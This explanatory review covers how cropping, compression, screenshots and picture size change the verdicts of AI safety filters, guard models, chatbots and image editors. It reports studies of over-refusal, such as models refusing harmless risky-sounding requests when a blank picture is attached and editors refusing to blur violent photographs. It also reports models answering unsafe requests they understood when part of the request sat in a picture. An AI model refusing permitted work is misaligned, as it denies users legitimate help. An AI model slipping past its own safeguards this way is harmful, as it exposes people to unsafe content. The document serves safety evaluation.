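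Unlike a crop, a collage gives each picture a smaller part of the frame. Qu and colleagues repeated pictures in grids, a layout common among AI-generated pictures, and three conventional classifiers generally made more errors as the pictures shrank. They used only 17 original pictures, too few to give a useful error rate. A screenshot also shrinks the photograph within the frame, so it may cause the same problem.

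Some classifiers also crop pictures themselves. By default, OpenAI's published code for CLIP scales a picture and then keeps only the central square, which removes more than half of a 1,080 × 2,340 pixel phone screenshot. If the photograph in the screenshot is in the middle, the crop usefully removes buttons and captions, but if the photograph is near the top, the classifier may receive only part of it. Two screenshots of the same post, taken at different scroll positions, could therefore get different results.

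### Why text in pictures is fragile

Shrinking or blurring a picture makes a caption unreadable long before it makes a body unrecognisable. Losing a single word can also change what a text means. If compression makes "not" illegible in "I will not hurt you", the sentence becomes a threat. A filter has to read text before it can judge it, so any edit that causes a misreading can change the verdict, even if the filter judges words perfectly.

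Older systems did this in two steps. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the letters into text, and a classifier then judged the text, sometimes together with the picture. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) examined how well this worked outside the laboratory. Researchers were then training hate detectors on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, which included a clean transcript of every caption. Memes found online don't come with transcripts, so the team collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and ran OCR on samples from both collections.

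The Pinterest memes were also more varied. An automatic sorter classed 15.3% of them as text on a plain background and 7.4% as screenshots, such as chat conversations. The corresponding figures for the Facebook memes were 1.4% and 3.0%, which the researchers attribute to sorting errors.

OCR errors made classification worse. On the same Facebook memes, with the same labels, a text-only classifier had an F1 of 0.41 with clean transcripts and 0.32 with OCR text. The combination of OCR settings that worked best on the Pinterest memes also did poorly on the Facebook memes, where its output scored 0.32 for similarity to the true text, compared with 0.67 on Pinterest.

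The best detector in the study, a simple classifier on top of CLIP, used no extracted text. It scored 0.56 on the Facebook memes and 0.57 on the Pinterest memes, though the Pinterest score is rough because the researchers labelled those memes by the search terms used to find them. Kirk and colleagues attribute the detector's performance to CLIP's huge and varied training data. CLIP can also recognise some words in pictures directly, which probably helped.

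VLMs have since made the separate OCR step unnecessary in many filters. The model receives the letters as part of the picture and can use the rest of the sentence, or the scene behind it, to work out a damaged word. But the letters still need enough pixels to be legible. In a chat screenshot of 1,080 × 2,340 pixels, a capital letter might be 36 pixels high. If ShieldGemma 2 squeezes the whole screenshot into its 896 × 896 input, the letter shrinks to 14 pixels, the height of a single patch. Each token then covers about 146 pixels of the screenshot's height, or more than two lines of text spaced 60 pixels apart. In a 224 × 224 input, common among CLIP-based classifiers, the letter would be less than four pixels high.

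Large current models mostly avoid this problem. For example, GPT-6 Astra's default setting would keep every letter in the screenshot intact. The risk is greater for small filters and for operators who choose a low resolution to save money. Li and colleagues recommend that developers use *Res-Bench*, their test of picture sizes, to find the resolutions at which a model starts to fail. The same limits apply to pictures of typed instructions sent to chatbots.

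Even a filter that reads the text in a picture perfectly may not act on it. The report on ShieldGemma 2 excludes harm that arises only when a picture and its text are combined, such as a harmless photograph with a threatening caption. The model may therefore pass such a picture both before and after an edit, in which case a flip test would not detect the failure.

### Newer guard models

Guard models are classifiers built from a VLM or language model to screen the inputs or outputs of other AI systems. LlavaGuard is one of the earlier open guard models for pictures. It comes in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and judges pictures against a policy that the operator can change (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024).

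As of early December 2026, no known public test covers LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 or Meta's Llama Guard 4 on cropped, recompressed or screenshotted pictures. ShieldGemma 2's report has "robust" in its title but gives results only for unedited pictures. Training on borderline cases raised the model's F1 for violence from 82.3% to 85.0%. This training might also make its verdicts more stable when pictures are edited, since verdicts on borderline pictures change most easily, but the developers did not test that.

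Filling this gap for ShieldGemma 2 would take little compute. Google's relabelled UnsafeBench test set has 603 pictures, so testing five edits of each would require about 3,000 extra runs of a fairly small model. The model also returns a score, so a tester could measure how much each edit changed the score as well as how many verdicts changed.

Llama Guard 4 would need a different test because, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it judges the picture together with the user's text and is not designed to classify pictures alone. The same crop could therefore change the verdict with one question but not with another. Meta also advises developers to send the guard pictures in the same resolution and proportions as those they send to the main model. If a developer sends the guard a thumbnail to save money, the guard might miss something that the main model can detect.

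Research on guard models has focused more on deliberate alterations. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), for example, studies optimised perturbations that make guards flag harmless pictures.

The closest test of ordinary edits on open VLMs concerns privacy. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested how LLaVA, another VLM called Phi-3-V and a third classifier labelled roughly 1,800 pictures as private or public when JPEG quality and lighting varied or noise was added. LLaVA was the steadiest, especially under compression. Phi-3-V was also robust to compression and lighting changes but was more sensitive to noise. Heavy noise raised the share of ambiguous answers from 7% to 33%, but compression did not raise it.

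Shrinking may explain some of this steadiness. The privacy researchers edited the pictures before the models resized them, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths out fine damage. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and two other VLMs that shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels. Blur and noise added before shrinking hardly changed the share of the models' answers that followed the picture. With the same levels added after shrinking, that share fell to between 34% and 37% at the strongest blur.

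If safety classifiers behave the same way, a small input size protects them from light compression damage but makes text and small objects harder to recognise. Newer models that accept larger pictures should read screenshots better, but they will also receive more of the damage from earlier saves. Shrinking does not help with a crop at either input size, because the crop has already removed the surroundings.

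## Chatbot refusals when the same picture is presented differently

Unlike a guard model, a chatbot can decline outright, decline and suggest something else, or describe the picture with a warning. Testers must decide which of these answers count as refusals, and their choice can change the result a lot.

### Eighteen models asked to describe typed text

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) showed 18 vision-language models pictures of typed instructions, with the request "Describe the image". They used 1,200 harmful instructions, 100 in each of 12 categories such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. Each had a harmless version with nearly the same wording. For example, a question about the best place to buy "stolen goods" became one about "woven goods".

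The researchers typed each instruction in black so that it filled the picture, then made five altered versions: text on a photographic background, text on random noise, slightly rotated text, smaller text and a Chinese translation. Including the originals, there were 14,400 pictures.

The request is harmless because the user asks only for a description, not for help with the instruction, so Ren and colleagues treat an outright refusal as over-refusal. Their ideal answer describes the picture and warns about the harmful text rather than repeating it without comment. Three language models sorted the answers, with an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1 on a sample of five models.

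The table shows the results for six of the models on the unaltered pictures.

| Model | Harmful text, refused | Harmful text, described with a warning | Harmless text, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 14.5% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 58.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 0.7% | 12.7% |

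The refusal rate for harmful text counts descriptions with a warning, the ideal answer, as refusals. This makes a big difference for GPT-5, which was counted as refusing about 34 of the 1,200 harmful pictures but gave the ideal answer to about 26 of those. GPT-4.1 was counted as refusing about 845 and gave the ideal answer to only two or three.

Most models described nearly all the matching harmless pictures, so the harmful wording made them refuse, not the format. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, and the paper gives two explanations: the model had trouble reading the text, or it followed the typed instruction instead of describing it. GPT-4.1 also followed the instruction in a harmless picture containing a request for a conversation, and the judges recorded this as a refusal although the model had not declined anything.

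These models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and Google released Gemini 2.5 the same year. OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has since released Gemini 4. DUAL-Bench is still useful for seeing how changing a picture affects refusals, but its rates are a poor guide to what today's chatbots refuse.

### What the altered versions did

Most of the alterations raised the models' refusal rates, typically by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 70% to 82% when the text was on a background of noise. Ren and colleagues suspect that its safety training included noisy pictures, perhaps as a defence against doctored ones, and that the model learned to treat noise as a warning sign. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not published the training data.

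GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose 12 points to 82%, which means it switched to refusing at least 39% of the harmful pictures it had originally described. It had described about 355 of the 1,200 originals, and at least 139 of those must have become refusals for the rate to reach 82%. The share is higher if it also described some pictures it had originally refused.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini varied by more than 25 points across the alterations, and Llama 4 Scout by more than 20. The GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that models which refuse often tend to be less robust.

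That conclusion is doubtful for GPT-5. Its refusal rate was 2.8%, so even an edit that reversed every refusal would have lowered the rate by only 2.8 points. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether GPT-5's refusals survive an edit. It is decent evidence that these alterations seldom make GPT-5 refuse, because the rate had plenty of room to rise.

Some large changes are also hard to see in the family averages. GPT-5-Nano answered directly for 86% of the harmful pictures in English and 62% in Chinese. There are three GPT-5 models and five alterations, so a 24-point change in one of the 15 combinations changes the average by only 1.6 points. Translation replaces the words, so it is not an ordinary edit, but a large change from cropping or compression could be just as hard to see in an average.

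The same problem came up in *Res-Bench*, the test of picture sizes. mPLUG-Owl3, one of the weakest models tested, had some of the steadiest scores, but Li and colleagues attributed this to their narrow range rather than to real robustness. A fairer comparison of refusals would use pictures that each model refuses about half the time. The self-harm pictures come closer to this for the GPT-5 family, which refused about 25% of them.

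The test images also show typed text on a background, so the model has to read a sentence rather than recognise a wound or a weapon in a photograph. The paper's introduction mentions mild cropping and resizing as examples of alterations, but the five that the researchers chose include neither. Smaller type somewhat resembles a shrunken screenshot, and text on a photograph somewhat resembles a meme, so the results are more relevant to shrunken screenshots and memes than to a photograph that someone has cropped or recompressed.

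### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that refuses more after an edit may have become better at spotting harmful requests, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task that involves telling two kinds of stimuli apart, measures these two changes separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

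Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the model's refusal threshold, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

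Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its criterion is 0. After an edit, it refuses 95% and 18%. Since z(95%) is 1.64 and z(18%) is −0.92, its sensitivity is still 2.56, but its criterion is now −0.36. The model has become stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would mistake this for an improvement.

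If the model had gone from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, its criterion would have stayed at 0 and its sensitivity would have dropped to 1.68. It would be no stricter overall, but it would make more mistakes of both kinds.

The z scale also allows a better comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Noise raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70.4% to 82%, an increase of 0.38 on this scale. The same increase would raise GPT-5's rate from 2.8% to about 6.3%, or 3.5 points. Noise could therefore have affected GPT-5 as strongly as GPT-4.1 while raising its refusal rate by less than the 5-point average for its family.

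DUAL-Bench's harmless twins are not much use for calculating sensitivity, because most models refused almost none of them. Measuring a threshold well requires harmless requests that sound risky enough for the model to refuse some.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 language models. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator gives a model before the user's request, moved the criterion much more than the sensitivity. Every model refused more readily under a prompt to refuse unsafe requests than under one to answer directly, with an average difference in criterion of 0.25. The test included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but with only 28 to 30 requests each. The requests were in text, but a test of edited pictures should probably keep both the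 system prompt and the question fixed.

### An empty picture can change the answer

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested how adding a blank picture affects refusals. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentioned a picture. They sent each request alone and then again with a plain white 1,024 × 768-pixel picture.

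The researchers tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of the models have an optional reasoning mode, and they tested those with it on and off, for 22 settings in total. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

The white picture clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the models stricter in 10 and looser in seven. Results for both sets of requests changed clearly in 14 settings, always in the same direction as each other. Sensitivity was less affected. It did not clearly change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

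Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Chinese model, had the largest rise in over-refusal. It refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without a picture and 74.1% with the white picture, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 90.1% to 96.8%. By the formulas above, its threshold became stricter by 0.73 and its sensitivity fell by 0.34. In the seven looser settings, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4 to 33 percentage points. These drops probably overstate the danger, because the researchers did not check whether the answers contained anything harmful.

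Across all the settings, the threshold moved up or down by an average of 0.42, compared with the 0.25 difference between the two kinds of system prompt in Gupta and Tanwisuth's test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and requests, but attaching any picture seems to matter about as much as some of the instructions operators write.

Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the white picture. The correlation between the two across the 22 settings was 0.97 for a single photograph and 0.93 for a set of 20. Qwen3-VL-2B would have refused a harmless but risky-sounding question about 78% of the time if someone had attached an unrelated holiday picture. Filler text of the same length as the picture did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed the comparison.

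These models process their input from left to right, so a picture placed after the request cannot change how the model processes the request. Yet adding the white picture there raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 46 to 82. When Zhang and colleagues blocked everything after the picture from drawing on it, refusals fell to 55. The picture therefore seems to affect the final decision to answer or refuse. They could not explain why some models become stricter and others looser.

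Most of this effect should cancel out in a test of ordinary edits, because the original and the edited copy are both pictures, but it may not cancel completely when an edit changes the picture's size. In six of the 15 settings with a clear shift, the largest white picture had a clearly different effect from the smallest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the threshold became stricter by 0.42 with the smallest picture and by 0.61 with the largest. Size never changed the direction of the shift, but shrinking a photograph could still change a few borderline verdicts even if everything in it stayed visible.

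### Does the picture matter, or only the words?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 open vision-language models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request rather than the picture. Zhang and colleagues present their result as a refutation of that paper.

The two studies' data agree more than this suggests. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-8B with harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that it refused 97.0% without a picture and 98.5% with a blank one, and the blank-image study found 96.9% and 98.5%. Such high rates left little room for an increase. In the blank-image study, the effect appeared only with harmless requests that sound risky, where the model's refusals rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues did not test such requests, so they could not have seen it.

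Refusals still seem to depend mainly on the request. For Qwen3-VL-8B without a picture, replacing a harmless request with a harmful one raised refusals from 2% to 97%, far more than any picture did in either study. But the picture clearly matters too, especially when the request is borderline.

Li and colleagues also tested harmful pictures with harmless questions, which is closer to how a safety filter works. They crossed eight kinds of picture with three kinds of question, producing about 11,300 combinations per model. When the question had nothing to do with the picture, nine of the 10 models refused 3% to 26% of the time with a harmful scene, compared with 1% to 6% without a picture. When the question asked for the steps of the activity in the picture, refusal rates for harmful scenes ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the model.

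Models usually refused typed harmful text more often than harmful scenes. With the question about steps, all 10 models did so, refusing typed text at rates from 62% to 100%. DUAL-Bench used only typed text, so its models might well have refused fewer photographs of comparable content.

These results also suggest that an edit is most likely to flip the verdict when the question is neutral and the harm is in the photograph. The model then has to rely on the picture, so an edit that hides or distorts the harmful part could easily change the verdict. If the question is openly harmful, the words will probably decide the answer, and cropping the photograph will make little difference. A tester who used only openly harmful questions would therefore find that refusals hardly ever flip.

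### Failing to see and failing to refuse

A chatbot may answer a question about a harmful picture because it failed to detect the harmful part, or because it detected it and answered anyway. Ordinary edits can cause the detection failure by removing detail, but it is harder to tell whether they also make a chatbot answer despite detecting the harm.

Res-Bench shows that picture size affects models' accuracy much more on questions that require reading text than on questions about the overall scene. Li and colleagues tested eight models at 12 picture sizes and fitted a straight line to their accuracy. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, the line rises from 30% to 76% for text questions, but only from 72% to 74% for scene questions. The actual text scores climb steeply at first and then level off.

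Some of the models in DUAL-Bench may have been unable to read its smaller type. Ren and colleagues say their alterations leave the models' ability to read the text completely unaffected, and they checked the pictures with Google's text-recognition software. But text that this software can read may still be too small for a particular VLM. In a preliminary run, small type reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 70% to 34% on harmful text and from 92% to 72% on harmless text. The harmless text contained nothing to refuse, so the 20-point fall there was probably a reading failure. Reading failures may have caused a similar loss on the harmful text, with greater caution accounting for the rest.

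Signal detection analysis cannot by itself separate a failure to read the picture from a more lenient refusal policy. Suppose an edit makes some harmful pictures unreadable, so that a model refuses 70% of them instead of 90%, and still refuses 10% of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity falls from 2.56 to 1.81, but its criterion also rises from 0 to 0.38, as if the model had become more lenient, even though its policy hasn't changed.

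*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can understand a harmful request and still answer it. The study used 972 unsafe requests, each written in a text-only version and a version with the same meaning that combined text with a picture. Four open models refused 57.5% of the text versions on average and 25.9% of the versions with pictures. That is a fall of 31.61 percentage points, or more than half, though the paper reports it as 31.61%. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate fell by 26 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 22.

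The researchers then checked whether the open models had misunderstood the requests with pictures. GPT-5.4-mini graded answers that were not refusals and judged that 83% to 98% of them, depending on the model, at least partly answered the unsafe request. On average, only 7% were off topic. This suggests that misinterpreted pictures do not explain most of the missing refusals.

The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. For LLaVA-NeXT, 69% of the graded answers only partly addressed the request, which may mean that the model didn't fully understand it. The researchers also seem to have graded samples rather than all the answers. For example, LLaVA answered 966 of the requests that included pictures, but its published percentages cannot come from 966 answers and fit a sample of 118.

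A test of the models' internals supports the same conclusion. From text requests, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates refused unsafe requests from safe ones. When they pushed the activity along that direction for 50 harmless requests with pictures, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. Pushes of the same size in two other directions produced refusals at most 18% of the time. So the mechanism that produces refusals still works when there is a picture, but unsafe requests with pictures often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the unsafe text requests were past the point where refusals begin, compared with 43% of the unsafe requests with pictures.

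This result differs from the blank-image study, where more settings became stricter than looser, probably because the requests were different. With a blank picture, the harmful request is still fully written out in words. The requests in MMALIGNER rely on the picture for part of their meaning, so their text is less explicit, and these models react mostly to the text.

Models can also decline to answer a harmless question when they can see the answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open VLMs everyday questions about pictures, then repeated the same questions and pictures with an instruction to be cautious and abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. On one set of 2,000 questions, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from 0% to 32%.

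To test whether the models were still using the pictures, the researchers damaged each picture and measured how much this changed the model's score for the first word of its answer. The score changed even when the answer was an abstention, so the picture still influenced the model. A tester therefore should not assume that a chatbot which says it "cannot determine" something has failed to see it, though the result does not prove that the model knew the answer, since a picture can also influence the decision to abstain. The same caution applies to image editors that decline a request.

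### What a test of edited pictures needs

None of these studies measured how often a chatbot that refuses a harmful photograph will answer once the photograph has been cropped, recompressed or re-photographed. Such a test would need to check whether the model still recognised the content of each edited copy. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a chatbot that answered because it could no longer make out the weapon in a blurry screenshot from one that saw the weapon and answered anyway.

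The most direct control is a second question about the same copy, such as "What is the man holding?" The tester should ask it in a new conversation, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. If the model refuses this question too, the tester can make a harmless version of the picture, in which the man holds an umbrella about the same size as the weapon, and edit it in exactly the same way. If the model can identify the umbrella after the edit, the edit has probably left enough detail to identify the weapon.

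DUAL-Bench had twins for its typed instructions. For photographs, a tester could start with the pairs of unsafe originals and safe edits in *SafetyPairs*. The safe twins would also provide the refusal rate on harmless images, which is needed to calculate sensitivity and criterion, as long as some of these images look risky enough for the model to refuse.

The tester needs to compare the answers picture by picture, because average accuracy can hide the harm an edit does. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs with 19 kinds of picture damage at five strengths. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers happened to become right, even as the models' support for previously correct answers weakened. An edit could therefore leave the average unchanged even though the model no longer detected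 the harmful detail in some pictures.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety tests include a picture without content, paired with both harmful and harmless requests. Tests of ordinary edits should ideally use two blank pictures, one the size of the original and one the size of the edited copy. If refusals differ between the two, size alone causes some of the changes in refusals.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 160 of 200 harmful photographs. After the tester shrinks them, it refuses 120, because 46 refusals have become answers and six answers have become refusals. The second question shows that the model can no longer identify the harmful object in 30 of the 46 pictures it now answers. Accepting larger pictures would probably fix many of those. The model still identifies the object in the other 16, so a higher resolution is unlikely to help, and the developer would have to look at the refusal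 training instead.

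## Image editors asked to retouch an unsafe picture

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can now edit pictures as well as describe them. A user can upload a photograph and ask for an ordinary edit, such as "improve the quality". If the photograph is violent or hateful, the system has to detect that from the picture, because the request contains no sign of it.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested four editing systems on requests to retouch unsafe pictures. Google's and OpenAI's systems refused more than 80% of requests with unsafe wording, but less than a quarter of neutrally worded requests to edit unsafe pictures.

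### How the study worked

The researchers took 660 pictures from UnsafeBench, 30 safe and 30 unsafe in each of its 11 categories. To avoid borderline cases, they scored the whole collection with OpenAI's moderation service and kept the lowest-scoring safe pictures and the highest-scoring unsafe ones in each category.

The researchers paired every picture with the same nine requests. Three were neutral requests to improve the quality, adjust the brightness and contrast, or crop for a better composition. Three were meant to reduce risk, such as by blurring sensitive or identifying details. The last three had unsafe intent, such as making harmful content more prominent. Because the wording was always the same, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures or from chance, as the researchers sent each request only once per picture.

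The systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ("Gemini"), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT") and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit, one hosted by Alibaba and one that anyone can download. A request counted as allowed if the system returned an edited picture, and as blocked if it refused or kept returning an error. Retries removed all the errors for Gemini and GPT. The hosted Qwen service never refused explicitly, but some of its errors persisted and were probably deliberate blocks.

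The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked, calculated from the published allow rates.

| Picture and request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe, risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe, unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe, risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
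| Unsafe, unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

The downloadable Qwen model blocked nothing. Across both kinds of picture, Gemini blocked 87.1% of the requests with unsafe intent and GPT 81.6%.

In the study, Gemini blocked 10.9% of harmless edits on safe pictures and GPT blocked 7.0%. The study reports higher averages, 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT, and describes them as covering edits on safe pictures, but they also include risk-reducing edits on unsafe pictures.

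### Words or picture?

For Gemini and GPT, the wording of the request affected blocking far more than the picture did. Replacing a neutral request on a safe picture with one that had unsafe intent raised the share blocked by about 75 percentage points in both systems. Keeping the neutral request but using an unsafe picture raised it by 14 points for Gemini and 16 for GPT.

When the wording of a request was unsafe, an unsafe picture raised Gemini's rate by only 0.4 percentage points and GPT's by 0.2. A lack of room to rise does not explain these small increases. If the picture had shifted Gemini's rate as much on the z scale as it did for neutral requests, the rate would have risen from 86.9% to about 95%.

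The researchers' own control test shows that "vision-blind" is still too strong. They sent the same nine requests with 200 everyday photographs unrelated to any of the risk categories. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the harmless edits to these photographs and GPT blocked 0.7%, well below their rates on the safe UnsafeBench pictures, many of which have themes close to a forbidden one. GPT also blocked 68.5% of the requests with unsafe intent on the everyday photographs, compared with 81.5% on the safe UnsafeBench pictures, so the picture's theme seems to affect GPT even when the words are unsafe. GPT was much better at detecting a risky theme than at telling whether a picture with that theme was actually unsafe.

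Both systems reacted most strongly to sexual pictures. GPT completed only about 40 of the 270 requests on unsafe sexual pictures across all nine wordings. Even if all 40 were neutral, it must have blocked at least 50 of the 90 neutral requests, or 56%. That leaves a block rate of at most 19% for neutral requests in the other ten categories. Yang and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to sexual pictures to the long history of nudity detection, which seems plausible.

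In the hate category, GPT did not usefully distinguish unsafe pictures from safe ones, allowing 68.1% of requests on unsafe pictures and 65.9% on safe ones. However, OpenAI's moderation service does not score hate in pictures, so the pictures it scored highest in this category may simply be the most violent or sexual.

The hosted Qwen service shows the opposite pattern from Gemini and GPT. It blocked 11% to 12% of requests on unsafe pictures and about 2% on safe ones, whatever the wording. Nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures were in the sexual category. The researchers think the service applies basic filtering to the text, but these results look much more like a nudity filter that checks only the picture.

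### What the companies say they check

Google and OpenAI both say they check pictures as well as words. According to Google Cloud, Gemini's image model may refuse a request, or a separate filter may block the prompt or the finished picture. The filters for violence and hate check both the prompt and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes separate checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the result.

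Brightening a photograph of an attack leaves the attack visible. If a system with all three of OpenAI's checks returned the brightened photograph, the violence would have passed two image checks. The study can't show whether such checks failed to detect the violence or detected it but allowed it.

Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRAGE* that newer editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI can refuse a request because of the picture, whatever the instruction.

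OpenAI tested its own checks with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and its grader classed 685 of the results as breaking the rules. The picture check caught 87.3% of those, more than the prompt check's 77.2%. This suggests that the low rate for neutral edits isn't simply due to a missing picture check. It does not refute Yang and colleagues, because OpenAI tested a later model, mostly on pictures the model had just generated, and judged them by its own policy.

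If an image editor checks the words and the picture separately, a strict picture check that stops someone from sharpening a photograph of a corpse would also stop them from blurring it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an added check that analyzes pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits. That is the right kind of check for this problem, but the card does not report how often the system completes neutral edits on unsafe pictures.

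### Should an editor refuse to brighten a violent photograph?

Yang and colleagues count every blocked neutral edit on an unsafe picture as a success, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. Brightening a violent picture may cause no new harm, because the violence is already there. A newspaper might want to brighten a dark photograph of a bombed street, an archive might want to restore a faded war photograph, and the cyclist might want a clearer picture of the knee for an insurance claim. But a sharper copy of a hateful or sexual picture may spread further.

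The categories make a 100% refusal rate an even stranger goal. They come from a content policy OpenAI published in 2022. "Political" covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and "public health" includes people who are ill. A system that blocked every neutral edit to an "unsafe" picture could therefore stop a newspaper from brightening a photograph of a march.

Gemini allowed 34.8% of all requests on the unsafe political pictures, compared with 70.4% for GPT, even though the study found nothing about political content in Google's policy. One possible reason is that politicians' faces might trigger a filter that Google Cloud lists for photorealistic pictures of celebrities. If so, Gemini's lower rate is weak evidence of how well it detects harm.

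OpenAI's published position supports allowing some of these edits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the company's rules for how its models should behave, says the rules allow gore only in appropriate contexts but let a model transform gore that the user supplies. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes a move away from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI doesn't completely ban swastikas, because they can have educational or cultural uses. GPT may therefore be following the policy when it brightens a violent photograph. That defence is weaker for hateful images, because a museum and someone who wants to spread a propaganda poster may make the same request to retouch it for very different purposes.

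The argument about evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because these systems generate a new picture instead of adjusting the original's pixels and can change details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for a successor to the Gemini model in the study, reports that characters do not always stay consistent between the original and the edited picture. An invented scratch or an altered face could make a photograph useless as evidence. Ordinary photo software can brighten or crop the photograph without that risk.

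Anyone can brighten or crop a picture with ordinary software, including someone who wants to spread a hateful one. Refusing these requests therefore inconveniences legitimate users little and prevents little harm. Whether a system refuses matters more when the request is to improve the picture's quality, because a generative system can add detail that a brightness slider cannot. The study pools the three neutral requests when it compares safe and unsafe pictures, so it doesn't show whether the systems treat requests to improve quality more strictly than the other two.

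The refusals of risk-reducing edits are much harder to defend. Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of these requests on unsafe pictures, only slightly less than for neutral edits. A teacher who wanted to blur a body in a war photograph before showing it to a class could be refused by a system that would have agreed to brighten the picture. Such edits are clearly feasible, since Nano Banana, Google's name for its Gemini image models, produced the safe versions in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*.

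Another way to test editors is to judge the result instead of counting refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026) gives a judging model the original, the instruction and the edited picture. Comparing the pictures would reveal whether a system had quietly removed the violence while improving the quality, which Yang and colleagues would count as allowing the request. But the judge's instructions don't make clear whether to flag the brightened war photograph, because they say to flag any edited picture that depicts harmful content but also to evaluate whether the edit introduced it. A tester should probably record the two answers separately, because the brightened photograph is still violent but no more so than the original.

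### How long the figures last

Nasery and colleagues warn that moderation "can change silently over time". They reran all their experiments on 10 June 2026 so that their final figures would all come from the same date.

Companies announce when they retire a model, but changes to filters are harder to track. In June, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December 2026, so the GPT figures came from a model that was close to being shut down when the study appeared. OpenAI says it has continuously improved its safety classifier and policies, but its *Changelog* lists no change to the filters on image editing from late May to early November 2026. It does list new editing models, whose filters may differ.

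A change unrelated to safety policy can also affect what a model detects. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and advised developers who use pictures to rerun their evaluations. These models answer in text, but a similar bug in an image editor's picture check could change which requests it refuses.

When an image editor starts failing, developers often have to guess what changed. In *DALL-E API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the company's older image models had begun rejecting innocent prompts, and suspects that OpenAI had applied a newer model's filter to them. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's forum, another developer reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image failed on nearly every edit one day, regardless of the picture and even without a prompt. These are anecdotes, and the second may describe an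 ordinary fault. But a tester who counted every missing picture as a refusal that day would have recorded a refusal rate near 100%.

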